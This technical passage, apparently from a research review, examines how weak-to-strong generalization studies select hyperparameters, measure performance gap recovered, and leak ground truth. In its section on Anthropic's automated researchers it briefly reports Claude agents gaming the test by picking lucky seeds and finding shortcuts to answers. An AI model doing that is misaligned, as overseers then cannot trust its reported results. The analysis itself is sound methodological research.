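PGR does not satisfy the bound's assumption because it can fall far below 0 or rise above 1 on a task with a small gap. In the following invented example, a team compares settings X and Y on six tasks, the last of which has a gap of only two points.

| Task | Supervisor | Ceiling | Student, X | Student, Y | PGR, X | PGR, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% | 68% | 72% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
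| 2 | 65% | 85% | 71% | 73% | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 70% | 90% | 78% | 82% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 62% | 82% | 72% | 70% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 58% | 78% | 62% | 68% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 88% | 90% | 89% | 87% | 0.50 | −0.50 |

Y is two points less accurate than X on both task 4 and task 6. On task 4 this lowers PGR by 0.1, and on task 6 by 1. The choice of summary therefore decides which setting wins:

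| Summary | X | Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean PGR | 0.38 | 0.33 | X |
| Median PGR | 0.40 | 0.45 | Y |
| Mean PGR, clipped to between 0 and 1 | 0.38 | 0.42 | Y |
| Total gain divided by total gap | 0.36 | 0.48 | Y |
| Mean accuracy | 73.3% | 75.3% | Y |
| Worst PGR | 0.20 | −0.50 | X |

The median is stable, but it can stay high even when a method does very badly on almost half the tasks. Omi and colleagues use the interquartile mean, a compromise that drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Their scores have the same form as PGR, with a random policy in place of the supervisor and an expert in place of the ceiling.

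Clipping scores to a fixed range restores the bound's assumption. *Using a thousand optimization tasks to learn hyperparameter search strategies* (Metz et al., 2020) rescaled losses to between 0 and 1 and clipped the worst ones because the raw values differed by orders of magnitude. But clipping PGR at 0 hides harm, because a student that does far worse than its supervisor gets the same score as one that matches it.

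Mean accuracy avoids the small denominator, and the team can use it to compare settings without training a ceiling. Averaging works here because every task uses the same unit. Chistyakov and colleagues give an example where the units differ, and one configuration has the best raw average error because it cuts the error on a single dataset by 36 points, even though it is the worst on every other dataset. They prefer to count how often a configuration beats a random alternative. In their tests this did better than averaging clipped errors, but they also scored the tests by win rate, which favors their rule.

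Dividing the total gain by the total gap is the same as averaging PGR with each task weighted by its gap. A task with a two-point gap then gets a tenth of the weight of one with a 20-point gap, so this average is a sensible default for choosing a setting. The worst case depends on a single task, which makes it too noisy for choosing a setting, but the report should include it so that readers can see failures like the one on task 6.

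### Bootstrapping over tasks

A bootstrap shows how much the result depends on which tasks the team happened to have:

1. From the list of *K* tasks, draw *K* at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep all the scores for a task together.
2. Recompute the summary for each setting, and the difference between settings.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

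In the example, Y's mean accuracy is 2 points higher than X's, with a 95% range from −0.3 to 4.3 points, and Y has the higher mean in 92% of the resamples. Y's mean PGR is 0.05 lower than X's, but the range for the difference (Y minus X) runs from −0.45 to 0.22, so X's lead is no evidence that X is better. With only six tasks, these ranges are probably too narrow, and they don't account for types of task missing from the list.

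If some datasets are related, the team should draw whole groups. For example, Omi and colleagues keep all datasets from the same environment together when testing a system that recommends algorithms. It also helps to choose the setting again in each resample. If the chosen setting keeps changing, either the team has too few tasks or several settings are about equally good.

Resampling test questions or rerunning with new random seeds shows only how precisely the team has measured these particular tasks. Chistyakov and colleagues warn that their error bars show variation between repetitions and do not cover uncertainty about new datasets.

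### How many datasets learned defaults have needed

The most direct evidence on how many tuning tasks are enough comes from research on default settings. Probst and colleagues learned defaults for six algorithms from about 34 datasets at a time and tested them on held-out datasets. Measured by AUC, the learned defaults beat the software packages' own for all six algorithms. Accuracy rose by 0.022 for gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, but by only 0.001 for the elastic net, and it fell by 0.001 for support vector machines. A few dozen datasets were thus enough for some algorithms but not for others, though the support vector machine package's default was harder to beat because it already adapts to the number of variables.

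Holzmüller and colleagues used 118 datasets to find defaults for gradient boosting that beat the libraries' defaults on 90 other datasets. On average, the new defaults still did worse than tuning on each dataset separately, as one would expect if sharing settings across datasets still reduced performance. Omi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they pooled the best tenth of runs from each training environment and took the median value of each setting. This raised the interquartile mean score on held-out environments from 0.47 to 0.70, while tuning on the environment itself reached 0.93. They attribute the remaining difference to the fact that the best values vary between environments.

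A team can reduce the number of candidates by tuning only the settings that matter. Van Rijn and Hutter (2017) studied 100 datasets in *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets* and found that a few settings, often the same ones across datasets, explained most of the variation in performance. Good values for these settings were less predictable. For each dataset, van Rijn and Hutter used the other 99 to learn which values tend to work, then searched mostly among those values. This beat a uniform search on average for every classifier they tried, but for one common type of support vector machine it helped on only 60% of datasets.

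Larger searches have needed more tasks. Metz and colleagues learned an ordered list of optimizer settings from subsets of 1,162 small training tasks, and needed more than 100 tasks to get near-optimal results on the others. Chistyakov and colleagues searched up to 16,000 configurations on 182 real datasets and gained almost nothing from the last two doublings of the search, which they attribute to overfitting to those datasets. *Mining Robust Default Configurations for Resource-constrained AutoML* (2022) lists similar overfitting among the shortcomings of earlier work.

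Like *Learning Multiple Defaults for Machine Learning Algorithms*, these last studies mostly learn a list of settings rather than a single one. A list reduces the performance lost by sharing settings across datasets, because the user can try every entry on the new dataset and keep the best. Choosing the best entry requires correct validation labels, so a weak-to-strong team would have to choose using weak labels or commit to one entry in advance.

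## How have published weak-to-strong studies chosen their settings?

In 2023, Burns and colleagues used a version of this protocol for their language tasks. Later papers tend to give less detail about tuning, and some teams used the target task's own ground truth to make at least one choice.

### Eight datasets for tuning, 14 for testing

Burns and colleagues tuned the settings of their methods on eight of their 22 language datasets, the proxy tasks, using only the smaller models in the GPT-4 family. They then used those settings on the other 14 datasets, the target tasks, and on GPT-4 itself. They chose only the stopping point separately for each dataset. They trained for at most two passes through the data and used agreement with held-out weak labels to decide when to stop, which requires no ground truth.

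This split makes the study's best-known result more credible. Adding the confidence term raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. If the team kept to the split, it did not tune the term on that student or on most of the datasets.

However, the median covers all 22 datasets, including the eight used for tuning. A median of 0.8 means that at least 11 datasets reached about 0.8. If all eight tuning datasets reached that level, as few as three of the other 14 may have done so. The team gave no separate median for the 14, but it numbered the datasets in its plot and said that numbers 5 to 12 were used for tuning, so readers can compare the two groups by eye.

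The team replaced the dataset names with numbers for confidentiality, so readers cannot tell which datasets these were or whether the four related ethics datasets all ended up on the same side of the split. If the team drew the eight tuning datasets at random, there is an 85% chance that the four were divided between the two sides. At most three of the 14 target datasets would then have had a close relative among the tuning datasets, which is unlikely to change the median much.

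The team's two descriptions of the split don't quite match. It tuned on eight of the 22 datasets, leaving 14 (64%) untouched, but it wrote in a footnote that "about half" were held out throughout the project. Perhaps it scored its methods on a few more datasets during development without tuning on them. The team did not state which labels it used to pick settings on the eight datasets, but it often compared results with ground truth during development, which suggests that it used ground truth there too.

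The weight on the confidence term is harder to explain, because Burns and colleagues gave no reason for using 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. They may have noticed on mid-sized students that the best weight grows with size, and extended the trend. Or they may have tried both weights on GPT-4 and kept the better one, which would be tuning on the held-out model. Whether they tuned on GPT-4 matters because the term helped most when the student was far larger than its supervisor, and did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students.

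### Choosing a method is also tuning

Chess and reward modeling each had their own training settings. The team made five passes through the chess puzzles in batches of 32, and one pass through the reward-modeling data in batches of 220. It did not explain how it chose these numbers. It treated chess and reward modeling as one task each, so it had no second chess or preference task to test frozen settings on.

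The team also used a different method for each kind of task. In its headline comparison, the NLP results use the confidence term. The chess results use a chain of models of increasing size, each labeling data for the next. The reward modeling results use an extra round of training on the text of the chatbot conversations, without the human preferences. The team had to look at ground-truth scores to know which method was best for each kind of task. In preliminary experiments the chain helped only a little on NLP and not at all on reward modeling, so a team that picked its method on chess and then used it unchanged on the other tasks would have gained little.

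Burns and colleagues first saw signs in linear probing experiments that the chain and the confidence term worked. Linear probing trains only a small classifier on top of a frozen model, so it takes less compute than full fine-tuning. They found that its results followed similar trends to full fine-tuning and used it to try out ideas quickly. Linear probing was thus a proxy for a training procedure rather than for an unfamiliar task.

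About ten other methods gave weak or inconsistent results. The team said it had not tuned them optimally and that some might work with better tuning. One of these methods, a variant of the confidence term, multiplies the supervisor's and the student's probabilities to get the training target. In preliminary experiments it beat plain fine-tuning on two NLP tasks but did much worse than the main confidence term.

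In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) later ran both versions on three of the 22 datasets, with different models. When a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters supervised one with 14 billion, the variant came within about one PGR point of the main term on two datasets and beat it by 15 points on the third. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, the variant scored between 0 and 5 points lower than the main term. The change of models may explain these results just as well as any difference in tuning. Even so, a method that fails without much tuning may be worth trying again.

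### Anthropic's automated researchers

Anthropic's April 2026 study involved far more searching, with nine copies of Claude looking for better weak-to-strong methods. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, open models with roughly 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues chose this pair because the performance gap was large, the small model did better than chance, and a training run took less than two hours.

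They built three yes-or-no tasks:

- In **chat preference**, the model predicts which of two chatbot answers is better.
- In **math verification**, it judges whether a solution to a math problem is correct.
- In **coding verification**, it judges whether a program solves a programming problem.

Each task had one test set similar to the training data and another that differed from it. The second test set for code, for example, contained harder problems. The agents searched for methods on the chat data, and the researchers reserved math and code to test whether the methods worked on other tasks.

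Two of the researchers tuned four earlier methods by hand, and their best PGR on chat was 0.23, compared with the agents' 0.97. One method trained the student on all the weak labels, and another trained it only on the most confident ones. A third drew labels from the strong model itself, and the fourth trained the strong model to write critiques that help the supervisor. Wen and colleagues do not state which labels the two researchers used for tuning.

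The 0.97 is probably too optimistic because the agents had unlimited access to test scores, which some of them used to pick lucky random seeds. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught gaming the test, but the ordinary selection effect remains because the winning method is still the one that scored best on the test set.

The size of that effect can be roughly estimated. If the test set had 1,000 questions, the student was about 70% accurate, and the gap between supervisor and ceiling was 20 points, random variation in the choice of test questions would give each PGR a standard error of about 0.07. The agents' 800 hours would allow about 400 two-hour training runs. If all 400 students were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would be about three standard errors, or 0.2, too high. The real figure would be lower because students tested on the same questions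 have correlated errors, but selecting seeds over several generations could raise it again. An error of this size could noticeably inflate the 0.97, but it could not account for most of the rise from 0.23.

Results on the held-out tasks support this reading. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, and even the code result was double that of the human-tuned methods. Their second-best method reached 0.75 on math but made performance worse on code. The two tasks were not entirely new, though. Agents had already worked on both and found shortcuts to the answers, which is why the researchers moved the search to chat.

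Because Wen and colleagues retuned the settings on math and code, these scores do not show how well settings frozen on chat would have worked. They also do not state which labels they used for the retuning. If they used ground truth, 0.94 and 0.47 are oracle scores.

Retuning could make a large difference because the agents' methods contain many settings. One method, which scored 0.75 on chat, rates each training example on four signals, such as whether the strong model represents the example much like others with the same weak label. It then adds up the signals and trains the student on the top-scoring half of the examples. Besides the learning rate, someone has to choose three relative weights, the share of examples to keep, the number of similar examples to compare and a preferred level of supervisor uncertainty. An agent that could check the PGR after every change had many chances to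 fit these settings to the chat data.

Measuring the transfer loss would take little extra work. A team could run the winning chat configuration unchanged on math and code, then compare its scores with those of configurations tuned on each task's ground truth. Wen and colleagues have published their code and datasets.

They recommend that future searches use several domains and that the resulting ideas then be tested on entirely new datasets. A second test set from the same domain was not enough to expose methods that exploited patterns in the data. On math and code, such methods also did well on the test sets that were supposed to differ from the training data.

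### The same values on every dataset

Lang and colleagues start from the idea that a strong student does not need weak labels for questions it can already answer. They train a classifier to predict whether the student can answer a question. If the predicted probability is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar questions.

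The team trains the classifier on ground-truth labels from ARC, a collection of science questions, and not on labels from the three datasets used for testing. This is a more ambitious use of a proxy task than choosing a setting's value, since the team trains a whole component on it and then applies that component to other tasks.

For most other choices, Lang and colleagues used the defaults in OpenAI's published weak-to-strong code. They added four values of their own, including the 0.8 cutoff, and used the same four for all three datasets and both supervisors. They don't say how they chose them. Using the same values throughout limits how closely they can be tuned to each dataset. But if Lang and colleagues chose the values by comparing scores on these three datasets, they had no held-out dataset among them.

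Their method beat six alternatives on every dataset with both supervisors. Its lead over the best alternative ranged from 0.06 to 2.35 accuracy points, small enough for tuning to matter.

The closest result was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, with the 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor, where the method scored 83.39% and the best alternative 83.33%. When Lang and colleagues trained the classifier on each of two other proxy datasets instead of ARC, BoolQ accuracy fell to 83.20% and 82.99%, both below the best alternative. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the method stayed ahead with all three proxy datasets.

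### A cutoff that depends on the number of correct labels

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, also trained a component on labeled data from elsewhere. A small network reads the weak supervisor's internal activations and estimates the probability that each weak label is correct. The student then trains only on the labels it rates most likely to be correct. For general-knowledge questions, they trained the network on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, and applied it unchanged to five other multiple-choice datasets. They chose the network's depth, learning rate and other settings by grid search, then fixed them for all evaluations within a domain. They do not state which labels the search used.

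The number of labels to keep did depend on the target task's ground truth. For each general-knowledge dataset, the team counted how many of the supervisor's answers were correct and kept that many labels, up to 2,000. The team says this gives every filtering method the same number of examples, so the results show which method picks better ones.

That makes the comparison between filters fair, but it gives all of them information that a real supervisor would lack. Suppose the supervisor is right on 600 of 1,000 questions. If the team keeps 600 labels, a perfect filter can keep exactly the correct ones. If it keeps 900, at least 300 of them are wrong, and if it keeps 300, it discards at least half of the correct ones. Without ground truth, the team would not know how many labels to keep.

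The count also affected how long students trained, because the team made three passes through the data when it kept fewer than 2,000 labels and one pass otherwise. The leak is smaller on large datasets, because once the count reaches its maximum, it shows only that the supervisor got at least 2,000 answers right.

For math, Uzunoğlu and colleagues used a similar count, reduced to allow for the filter's mistakes. For chess, they kept 50,000 puzzles regardless of the supervisor's accuracy, so they needed no count. But they tried three ways of generating each model's moves, from always taking the likeliest move to sampling freely, and reported the best accuracy, which is an oracle search over three candidates. They did this for every model, so it probably didn't favor one method by much, though it may have raised all the scores slightly.

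The team also offers a way to set the cutoff when nobody knows the right number of labels. It takes 3,000 chess puzzles with known answers and looks for the lowest trust score that keeps the error rate among the selected labels below 10%. To allow for chance, it adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality to the observed error rate:

$$U(\theta) = \hat{r}(\theta) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n(\theta)}}.$$

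θ is the cutoff, *n*(θ) is the number of puzzles that pass it, r̂(θ) is the share of those puzzles with wrong labels, and δ is 0.1. The chosen cutoff keeps 474 of the 3,000 puzzles, or about 16%. The margin is √(ln 10 / 948), or about 0.05, so the observed error rate can be at most about 5%.

This margin is valid for a single cutoff fixed in advance, but the team compared 3,000 of them. A union bound replaces δ with δ/3,000, which doubles the margin to about 0.10. No cutoff then meets the 10% target, and the lowest upper limit is 15.1%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report this problem and suggest comparing only about 100 cutoffs as one remedy. By the same arithmetic, the limit would still be about 13%, so the team would also need more labeled puzzles. In practice, the error rate on the remaining puzzles stayed below 10%.

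Even a small labeled sample of the target task is target ground truth, so a team following the protocol would calibrate the cutoff on proxy tasks and freeze it. The team would then lose the guarantee, because a trust score of 0.9 might correspond to a different error rate on the target than on the proxies.

### Choosing without labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, do without a weak supervisor and have the strong model label the data itself. Their algorithm looks for a set of labels that fit together. It gives each candidate set a score,

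$$U = \alpha P - I,$$

where *P* measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, and *I* counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same math problem both labeled correct. The weight α balances the two.

The team always started with a weight of α = 50. A high weight usually gives better labels but can make the algorithm reject so many new ones that the search becomes very slow. When that happened, the team sometimes lowered α to 20 or 30, judging only by search speed on the training data, without using validation data. The supervisor of a superhuman model could choose α the same way.

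The way Wen, Ankner and colleagues chose the weight falls short of a frozen rule, because they give no threshold for when a search is too slow and do not report which tasks got which weight. Their basis for other settings is less clear. For example, the algorithm starts from eight randomly labeled examples, which they say often worked well, but they do not state how they judged this.

The team did take care to keep ground truth away from the algorithm. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, a model fine-tuned on its own labels reached 90.9% accuracy, against 92.0% for one fine-tuned on ground truth. The team thought results like this looked too good, so it copied the data into a new file without the labels and reran the algorithm. One author also reproduced the findings with separate code. These checks make it very unlikely that the algorithm trained on the correct labels by accident,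 but they don't show whether ground-truth scores influenced its design.

One comparison in the same paper leaks a very small amount of ground truth. An older method called CCS finds a direction in a model's internal activations that separates true statements from false ones, but it does not identify which end is "true". Wen, Ankner and colleagues tried both ends and reported the more accurate one for each dataset. This uses one bit of ground truth per dataset, but it helps a competing method, so it does not inflate their own method's advantage. One of the methods the Claude agents developed also uses CCS, and it picks the end that agrees with most of the weak labels. This requires no ground truth and should work as long as the supervisor is right more often than wrong.

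### Who used which labels

The table lists each of a team's choices separately, because a team often used different labels for different settings. It includes the EleutherAI replication of the original experiment.

| Study | What the team chose | Labels used to choose | What the team held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, NLP | Settings of the methods | Not stated; probably ground truth on 8 datasets | 14 datasets and GPT-4 |
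| Burns and colleagues, NLP | Stopping point | Weak labels | Ground truth |
| Burns and colleagues, chess and reward modeling | Number of passes, batch size | Not stated | GPT-4, but no tasks |
| EleutherAI | Anything chosen on validation data | Weak labels | Ground truth of the test set |
| Wen and colleagues, human researchers | Settings of four earlier methods | Not stated | Not stated |
| Wen and colleagues, agents on chat | Methods and settings | Ground truth, through test scores | Math and code |
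| Wen and colleagues, math and code | Settings only | Not stated | Not stated |
| Lang and colleagues | Four values, shared by all datasets | Not stated | Not stated |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues | Settings of the trust network | Not stated | Not stated |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues, knowledge and math | Number of labels to keep | Ground truth of the target's training data | Test questions |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues, chess | Way of generating moves | Ground truth of the test set | Nothing |
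| Wen, Ankner and colleagues | Weight α | None | All ground truth |
| Wen, Ankner and colleagues | Other search settings | Not stated | Not stated |

When an entry is "not stated", the team may have used the target's ground truth to choose the setting, or it may have taken a conventional value and never tried another. Readers can't tell which, but one sentence in the paper would usually clarify this.

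A team that borrows default settings and does no tuning of its own can also end up testing on a dataset whose ground truth helped to choose those settings. Lang and colleagues tested on SciQ, BoolQ and CosmosQA, which are all among the 22 language datasets in the original study. Burns and colleagues tuned on eight of those 22 without naming them. If the eight were a random draw, there is a 76% chance that they included at least one of the three. Teams that use the defaults in OpenAI's published code face this problem only if those defaults came from that tuning, which they may or may not have.

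## Which settings carry over from one task to another?

A single learning rate seems to work acceptably on many language tasks. The stopping point, the weight on the confidence term and the filtering threshold carry over less well, because their best values depend on how often and in what ways the supervisor is wrong. Most of the evidence is indirect, because researchers have compared settings and methods across many tasks but have rarely measured the transfer loss itself.

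### One recipe for 21 datasets

The broadest test of a shared recipe is EleutherAI's replication, in which Qwen1.5 0.5B supervised Llama 3 8B. The team began with 25 datasets: the 22 from the original study, one of which (SciQ, a set of science questions) was used in two versions, and two new ones. They excluded four datasets on which the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999 AUC, since there was no gap to recover, and kept the other 21.

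The team used the same settings for every dataset. It trained the models for three passes through the data in batches of 32, with a learning rate of 0.0005 for the supervisor and 0.00008 for the student. Both used LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The weight on the confidence term was 0.5, and the team used each student's AUC on held-out weak labels to decide when to stop training it.

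The recipe had a positive PGR on all 21 datasets, so it did not fail badly on any of them. But the team did not tune it for each dataset separately, so we don't know how much that would have helped. Its attempts to improve on the recipe mostly failed. In one, the trained student relabeled its training data and a fresh copy of the model learned from the new labels, but two rounds of this brought no consistent gain. The team suggests that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly everything Llama knows about these tasks, in which case better settings would have helped little.

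### Learning rate

Other teams have also needed few exceptions. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) used a learning rate of 0.00001, except with the two smallest GPT-2 models on SciQ and a set of product reviews, where it used 0.00005. EleutherAI's two learning rates differed by a factor of six between models but stayed the same across datasets. Both choices suggest the best rate depends more on the model than on the task.

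A learning rate shared across tasks may seem to transfer better than it does, because the stopping rule can compensate for a bad rate. Early in training, a higher rate moves the model about as far as more steps at a lower rate would. If the rate is too high for one dataset, the student will start copying the supervisor's errors sooner, and a good stopping rule will end training sooner. A team that fixes both the rate and the number of steps loses this correction.

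### Number of steps and the stopping point

The amount of training data can change whether a student should stop training early. *From Linear to Nonlinear* simulated a supervisor with 85% accuracy and training sets of three sizes. With 75 examples, the student learned to reproduce every weak label and ended up no better than its supervisor. With 2,000, a student trained to the end did much better than the supervisor. With 20,000, the student became almost perfect early on and then got worse as training continued. A rule of training to the end that was right for 2,000 examples would therefore have been wrong for 20,000.

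The same paper tested a task built from images of handwritten digits, in which every student made 300 passes through its data:

| Training examples | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% | −1.4 |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% | +2.4 |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% | +2.0 |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% | +0.8 |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% | +0.7 |

The rise and fall match the theory, but the evidence is weak because each row averages five runs, and the student's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 4 points between runs.

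*Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about data size, using ordinary noisy data and a simplified neural network that trains only its last layer. In that setup, the best stopping time was earlier for noisier data but did not depend on the number of examples. If fine-tuning behaved this way, a fixed number of steps would carry over between datasets of different sizes better than a fixed fraction of a pass through the data. A team can compare the two on its proxy tasks.

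The best time to stop training also depends on the complexity of the task. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyzes a very wide student of the same simplified kind, trained on the predictions of a narrower supervisor. The student learns the simple components of a task before the complex ones. The supervisor's errors lie mostly in components near the limit of what it can represent, so the student learns them last. The best time to stop is after the student has learned the task but before it learns those errors. If training continues, the student ends up reproducing the supervisor.

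Their formulas allow a comparison between two tasks. Let *d* be the number of input variables, and give the supervisor *d*⁵ neurons. The simple task is a pattern of degree 2 and the complex one a pattern of degree 4, where a higher degree means a function that varies more rapidly. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the squared errors are:

| When training stops | Error on the simple task | Error on the complex task |
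|---|---|---|
| At the best time for the simple task | *d*⁻⁶ | 1 |
| At the best time for the complex task | *d*⁻⁵ | *d*⁻² |
| Never (same as the supervisor) | *d*⁻³ | *d*⁻¹ |

A stopping time tuned on the complex task still beats the supervisor on the simple one, although it loses a factor of *d*. A stopping time tuned on the simple task fails on the complex one, because training stops before the student has learned it. In this model, tuning on tasks more complex than the target is therefore safer than tuning on simpler ones. The same conflict can arise within a single task that has simple and complex parts. If the supervisor cannot represent part of the task, no stopping time improves on the supervisor by more than a constant factor.

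These results are for an infinitely wide student. They also rely on an approximation that Oliveira and Paquette support with simulations but do not prove for these networks.

The kind of error matters as well as the number of errors. Burns and colleagues made several sets of flawed labels for the same dataset, all with the same error rate, and PGR varied widely between them. One set came from a real weak model. They made each of the others by flipping ground-truth labels, either at random or on one type of example: the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, the examples where the strong ceiling was least sure, or those where it was most confidently right.

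The course of training also depended on the kind of errors in the labels. With a real weak model's labels, accuracy often showed the usual rise and then fall. When the errors were on the longest prompts, accuracy fell much sooner, presumably because prompt length is so easy to learn. With random errors, students often improved throughout training, since there was no pattern to copy. A team that tuned on tasks with nearly random errors would conclude that it should train to the end, which could erase the gain on a target task with systematic errors.

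The same team isolated the cause in a simpler experiment. They trained linear classifiers on a language model's internal features for SciQ and gave each supervisor only some of the student's features, so that the student could reproduce the supervisor's predictions exactly. The student barely improved on these supervisors. When the team replaced the supervisors' labels with labels of the same accuracy whose errors were random, the student did far better than its labels. The team then added random flips to the labels of one of the restricted supervisors. The student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, so it had filtered out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

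Sometimes the student already knows the task so well that it does best with no training. On chess, some large models fine-tuned on labels from much weaker supervisors chose worse moves than they had before fine-tuning.

### Weight on the confidence term

Researchers have used very different weights for the auxiliary confidence loss. Burns and colleagues used 0.5 or 0.75, depending on the size of the student. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) uses 0.2, because its authors trained in small batches and worried that the loss would be unstable within a single batch. *Generalizing Trust* (2025), which examines whether trustworthiness carries over from weak models to strong ones, reports that performance tended to fall steadily as the maximum weight rose from 0 to 1. A team that tuned on those trustworthiness tasks would have fixed the weight near zero and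 missed the large gains that Burns and colleagues found on language tasks.

Batch size can matter because the original version of the term sets its cutoff so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes". Even if the classes are balanced overall and the student ranks every example correctly, this cutoff mislabels an average of about 7% of examples in random batches of 32 and about 19% in batches of four, because the true share of "yes" answers tends to be further from half in smaller batches. EleutherAI processed one example at a time but set the cutoff at the median of the latest 32 predictions, which avoids most of this problem.

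Class balance matters for a similar reason. If 90% of the correct answers are "yes", a cutoff that labels half the examples "yes" mislabels about 40% of them, even for a perfect student. Burns and colleagues got poor results from confidence losses when the classes were highly unbalanced or when they left out the balancing step.

The benefit also depends on how easily the student can copy the weak labels. In an extreme test, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to each prompt stating the weak supervisor's answer. Average PGR fell from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence term, and from about 0.2 to almost zero with plain fine-tuning.

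EleutherAI's comparison shows how much the effect can vary even among language datasets and with a fixed weight. Students trained with the term at 0.5 did better than plain students on 16 of the 21 datasets. That sounds convincing, but the team's statistical tests were less clear:

| Test | What it uses | One-sided *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Sign test | Number of wins | 0.013 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | Number of wins and the ranks of the differences | 0.079 |
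| Paired *t*-test | Average difference, relative to its variation | 0.135 |

EleutherAI reported the last two. The sign test is simple to add. If the term were equally likely to help or hurt on each dataset, the chance of at least 16 wins out of 21 would be 27,896/2²¹, or about 0.013.

The tests disagree because the losses tended to be larger than the wins. The Wilcoxon test ranks the 21 differences by size, ignoring direction, and compares the ranks of wins and losses. A *p*-value of 0.079 implies that the five losses had an average rank of about 15, compared with 11 for all 21 differences. Large losses lower the average difference and make the differences more variable, and both effects weaken the *t*-test's evidence for a gain. For example, if there were 16 wins of one point and five losses of three points, the average gain would be only 0.05 points.

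The sign test is therefore decent evidence that the term helps on most datasets of this kind, though its *p*-value is somewhat too low because two of the datasets are versions of SciQ. There is only weak evidence that the term raises the average, which is what matters to a team that freezes the setting with the highest mean PGR. EleutherAI expected only a small effect from models of this size, and the term may help larger students more.

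Which method is worth tuning can depend on the kind of task. Bootstrapping, which uses a chain of increasingly large models, helped more on chess than on language tasks. Burns and colleagues suggest this is because plain fine-tuning on chess recovered less of the gap as the difference between the two models grew, so several small steps could beat one large one. On language tasks, PGR held steady or rose with the difference, so small steps could help little. A team could look for this pattern on its proxy tasks, but checking it on the target task would require ground-truth labels.

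### Filtering threshold

Burns and colleagues found that their confidence filter helped only when the weak labels were very poor (around 60% accurate), on both chess and language tasks. One explanation is that the filter improves the labels but discards useful examples. The filter removed at least 80% of the student's data, probably including most of the hard examples, since supervisors tend to be most confident on easy ones.

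Other experiments by the team show that losing hard examples can itself lower accuracy. The team rated each example by the smallest model that could reliably answer it, then trained models on only the easier examples, using correct labels and the same number of examples each time. Test accuracy generally rose as the team allowed harder examples in, although large models often did well even with only easy ones. On chess, training on easy puzzles improved average accuracy but left accuracy on the hardest puzzles the same as, or slightly worse than, it was without fine-tuning.

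The benefit of removing errors outweighs this drawback when the labels are very poor, but better labels contain fewer errors to remove, and the drawback remains. A threshold tuned on proxy tasks with 60% accurate labels could therefore lower the score on a target task with 80% accurate labels.

EleutherAI tried a milder filter based on the student's internal activations instead of the supervisor's confidence. It fitted a simple classifier to those activations and dropped the 10% of examples where the classifier disagreed most strongly with the weak label. All three versions of this filter did worse than training on all the examples.

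Part of the difficulty may be that no single percentage suits all datasets. If 2% of the labels are wrong, dropping 10% of the examples discards correctly labeled examples amounting to at least 8% of the dataset. If 30% are wrong, at least 22% of the remaining labels will still be wrong. The first step of TopoFilter, one of the three versions, has no preset percentage, and on seven datasets it removed more than 10%. An adaptive rule like this could in principle suit more tasks, but here it did no better than the fixed percentage.

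### Regularization strength

Regularization discourages a model from fitting its training labels too closely. Burns and colleagues tried stronger weight decay, which keeps the model's parameters small, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. They also tried LoRA with a range of ranks, which control how many parameters it adds. None of these helped significantly, so a default value would have carried over for their language models because the setting made little difference. They note that regularization could matter more for students that are better at copying the supervisor's errors.

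Theory suggests that the best value could vary a great deal in such cases. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) study linear models with a ridge penalty, which shrinks a model's coefficients toward zero. They prove that no ridge penalty on the student will let it beat its supervisor unless the supervisor's own penalty was too small. The right penalty for the supervisor depends on the noise in its labels and on the number of input variables per training example. A student with fewer examples than input variables may need a penalty within a certain range, and sometimes no value works.

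A special case shows how this affects transfer. Suppose the supervisor has no penalty and the student has unlimited data. Let the true signal have strength 1 and the supervisor's squared error be *V*. With penalty λ, the student learns the supervisor's predictions divided by 1 + λ. This shrinks the copied error, but also the signal, so the student's squared error is

$$\frac{\lambda^2 + V}{(1+\lambda)^2}.$$

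The best penalty is λ = *V*, which is the supervisor's own error. For two tasks with different supervisor errors, the formula gives:

| Student's penalty | Student's error when *V* = 0.05 | Student's error when *V* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (copies the supervisor) | 0.050 | 0.500 |
| 0.05 | **0.048** | 0.456 |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | **0.333** |

If a team tunes on the task with the poor supervisor and freezes the penalty at 0.5, the student's error on the other task is more than twice its supervisor's. Tuning on the task with the better supervisor is safer but loses most of the possible gain.

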